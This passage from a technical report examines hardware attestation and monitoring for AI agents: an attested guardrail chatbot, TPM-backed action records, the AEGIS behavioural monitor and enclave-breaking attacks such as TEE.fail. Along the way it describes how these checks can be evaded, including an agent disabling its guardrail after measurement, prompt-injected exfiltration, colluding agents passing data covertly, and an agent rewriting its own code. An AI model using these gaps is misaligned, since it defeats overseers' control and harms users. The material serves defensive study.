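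The researchers built a version with OpenClaw and GPT-5.1 and ran it as a chatbot on Telegram. In their example, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new cryptocurrency token, and the agent advises against it and attaches an attestation. This version signs a hash of the reply but not of the question. A dishonest developer could therefore present the guarded agent's reply to one question, with its valid attestation, as the answer to another. This would be hard to do with a long answer that mentions the token, but easy with a short "yes".

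To test the checks, Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the report in 100 and the reply in another 100. Verification failed every time. Sound hashes and signatures almost guarantee this result, so the tests mainly show that they implemented the checks correctly. The researchers did not test whether a malicious agent could interfere with the guardrail from inside the enclave.

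| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter, Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Agent's reply in that test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Fact checker, Loki | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Agent's reply in that test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Signing a report adds a tenth of a second. The paper gives an average overhead of 34%, which matches the first two rows; all four average 30%. These percentages are rough because the times varied widely from run to run. Server costs rose 18.5-fold, from about one cent an hour to 19 cents, which is still under $5 a day. The increase is mainly because the whole package has to fit in memory, which requires a larger machine.

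### What the guardrail proof does not show

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety, because the guardrail itself may work poorly. In their test, Llama Guard caught 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of its alarms were false. The unsafe messages it missed could still carry valid reports. A malicious developer can also study the public code and keep testing the agent until its replies get past the guardrail.

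The unmeasured agent is another weakness. If it can run commands inside the enclave, it might disable the guardrail after the enclave has taken the measurement. The researchers suggest accepting only prompts from the developer, not executable code. That would remove much of the risk but would also rule out private plugins that contain hooks or scripts.

Part of the guardrail also ran outside the enclave, because the wrapper sent text to Llama Guard through OpenRouter, a commercial model router. The attestation could show that the wrapper requested a verdict from OpenRouter and applied it, but not that the verdict came from Llama Guard. With the right settings, the wrapper can confirm that it has reached the real OpenRouter, but Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

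### Tying an action record to a measured machine

Signing an agent's action records has the same weakness as storing them in a protected log, because a modified harness could sign false entries. Sokolov points out that the signature shows which key signed the record but not what software used the key.

His proposal, first posted in June 2026, combines RFC 9334 with what he calls an action evidence package, a signed record of what the agent did, who authorised it and the outcome. The TPM's signed report includes a hash of the recorded outcome and a fresh nonce from the verifier. If someone later changed the recorded outcome, it would no longer match the report.

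For each action, an auditor then uses the record and the operator's policy to classify the action as authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate, and the hardware report to classify the machine as attested, contested or expired. "Contested" means that the signature is valid but the measurements differ from the reference values, and "expired" means that the evidence is out of date. Sokolov considers "authorised, contested" the most interesting failure, because the record alone would not have revealed a problem.

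| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct measurements and a fresh nonce | Attested |
| A changed measurement in the register for the model | Contested |
| An old report sent in reply to a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome presented with a genuine report | Rejected |

The tests used a simulated TPM on one workstation, an invented action record, and a label in place of a real model's hash. Sokolov presents them to show that the parts work together and makes no claim about real hardware. For the many agents whose model runs on a provider's servers, a TPM in the user's laptop can measure the harness on that laptop but not the model.

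Even on real hardware, both answers could be positive for a compromised action. With postmark-mcp, the record would have shown an ordinary email. If the machine did not measure its MCP servers, or the operator had approved the malicious version, the result would have been "authorised, attested" even though the email also went to the attacker.

### AEGIS and attestation of behaviour

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies the word "attestation" to what an agent does after it starts. It presents AEGIS, which was built for research computing clusters, where many users share storage and machines. AEGIS addresses the risk that an agent with valid credentials follows an attacker's instructions, perhaps from a poisoned data file. The cluster has to allow the agent's encrypted connection to the model provider, so the agent can send data out through it.

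AEGIS starts with a profile of what the agent may do in a job, including which folders, network addresses and tools it may use and how much data it may send. A person can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model derive it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number so that nobody can substitute a looser one.

On each machine, eBPF probes record the files the agent opens, the programs it starts, its connections and how much data it moves. A collector signs this evidence every second and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also checks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing to a shared file that another soon reads, which may mean the two are passing data covertly. Depending on the severity of a violation, AEGIS slows the agent down, removes its access to shared storage,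 suspends the job, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

| Attack | Median data sent before detection |
|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a shared data file | 68 bytes |
| Instructions left in a temporary folder by another user's job | 50 bytes |
| A compromised tool | 519 bytes |
| Two agents working together to send data out | 503 bytes |

AEGIS caught each attack in all three trials, after a median of about 500 milliseconds. The researchers started each attack halfway through a one-second reporting interval, so the half-second delay follows from the design of the test. With a ten-second interval, detection took five seconds. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time. The probes slowed file reading by 28% in a worst-case test that only read files.

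In a separate simulation, AEGIS detected all four attacks, while network filtering, file auditing and a strict sandbox each caught two. But AEGIS caught the supply-chain attack, which used a compromised tool, only when an optional list of known injection phrases was turned on. The list is off by default, and an attacker who controls a tool can choose wording that is not on it.

None of the 42 harmless actions, drawn from six workflows that the researchers wrote, triggered a false alarm. Even if those actions were a random sample of real work, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8.4%. The results also depend on the profile, because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, an action that the profile doesn't cover does not count as a violation. An agent could therefore leak a file it is allowed to read by sending it to an address it is allowed to contact, as long as it stays within its data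 limit.

Hardware does not back AEGIS's signatures. The system assumes that the kernel and collector are uncompromised, so a compromised kernel could supply false events that the collector would then sign. A hardware report could show that the approved kernel and collector loaded, and AEGIS could track the agent from then on. Li and colleagues call their work complementary to platform attestation but did not combine the two.

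### What a valid report leaves open

A hardware attestation report identifies the code loaded into a protected area. In several of the earlier cases, the harm could have occurred without changing such a report.

| Problem | Example | Would the hardware report change? |
|---|---|---|
| The approved code is malicious | A reviewer accepts postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | No, it would match the reference value |
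| The agent fetches code later | Cursor's installer downloads LiteLLM | Only if something measures each new library before it runs |
| The agent fetches text later | A skill sends the agent to a web page whose content changes | No |
| An attacker changes the agent after it starts | OpenClaw rewrites its own source code | Not before a restart, and then only if the machine measures that code |
| The harm happens elsewhere | Thieves use Drift's tokens from their own computers | No |

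In the first row, attestation has the same limit as pins and signatures. In the last row, a protected area would help only if it held the private key of a bound token.

An attacker can also interfere from outside with code that loaded correctly. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes a flaw that might have let a malicious hypervisor corrupt a protected virtual machine's stack pointer while the machine ran. The measurement taken when the machine loaded would still have been correct. AMD released fixes.

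An attestation report is only as reliable as the chip maker's design. In 2026, researchers described Fabricked, an attack that exploits how AMD's server processors set up memory routing at startup. According to Tom's Hardware, a malicious cloud host could use it to read and change protected memory and to forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time and needed no physical access. Users who rely on attestation because they don't trust their cloud provider would have been exposed to that provider.

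### Physical attacks on protected memory

Three attacks published in 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, and some operators of protected systems dismissed physical attacks as feasible only for well-equipped laboratories.

| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | Access needed | Protection broken |
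|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | The server's motherboard | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | The server's memory | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | The newer DDR5 | Under $1,000 | The server's memory and control of its kernel | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

The figures for Battering RAM come from KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham, and the cost of WireTap comes from The Hacker News (2025). Battering RAM redirects memory requests so that the attacker can read or change protected data. WireTap and TEE.fail only let the attacker observe encrypted data. These processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text, and the attacker can learn to recognise values without breaking the encryption.

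In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted the key that an Intel processor uses to authenticate its attestation reports. The machine was fully up to date, and Intel's service rated it as trusted. With the key, they could sign a report for any software, on a machine with no protection. They also presented the attestation of an NVIDIA graphics processor in another computer as their own, and ran a language-model application outside the protected area while it passed NVIDIA's checks.

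A report forged this way passes all three checks that Bicakci lists, because its signature is genuine, it contains whatever measurement the verifier expects, and it includes the fresh nonce. KU Leuven adds that Battering RAM leaves no trace. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that TEE.fail takes three minutes, so an attacker might need only brief physical access to the server.

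Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption was never meant to stop an attacker with this kind of physical access, and it did not plan to issue a CVE number. It said that an integrity mode on newer processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and advised anyone who relies on an attestation report to find out how well the machine's owner physically secures it. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also placed physical attacks outside the product's scope and offered no fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

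The risk depends on who has physical possession of the server. A company that attests machines in its own locked building faces little new risk from its staff. The risk is greater when a stranger offers an agent on their own hardware, because the attestation report is supposed to check the claims of the same person who has access to the memory. In Jin and colleagues' set-up, the server belonged to Amazon, so a dishonest developer would first have had to get into an Amazon data centre.

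After the disclosure, some operators began to require proof that a processor was in a known data centre, or to accept only processors on a list. Both measures make the attacks harder, but they require trusting the data centre's operator, and this hardware was partly meant to remove that need. KU Leuven names maintenance staff among the people who could carry out Battering RAM.

### How far agent products had adopted attestation

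In April 2026, Bicakci described commercial use of attestation for running models. Microsoft's Azure Confidential AI Inferencing ran a language model inside a TDX virtual machine and published a policy naming the approved versions of the model, its runtime and its system prompt. Anthropic had published a technical design for a similar service. Customers can use these systems to check how the provider handles a prompt, but the systems do not cover the harness, plugins and local MCP servers on the customer's machine, where most of the compromises in the earlier cases happened.

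The attested agents were at an earlier stage of development. Jin and colleagues released their code and ran a working chatbot, Li and colleagues tested AEGIS on a single server, and Sokolov used only an emulated chip. Developers could also run an agent in a TDX virtual machine with dstack, a general toolkit for packaged programs, but Chuang and colleagues showed that the TEE.fail attack defeats dstack's guarantees. These sources don't report what share of agent products use attestation. Zhu and colleagues checked 40 coding harnesses for ten mechanisms, the broadest of the earlier comparisons, but attestation was not one of them.

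Coding agents would be awkward to attest because they change often. An operator would need new reference values for every harness release and every plugin update, including those installed in the background.
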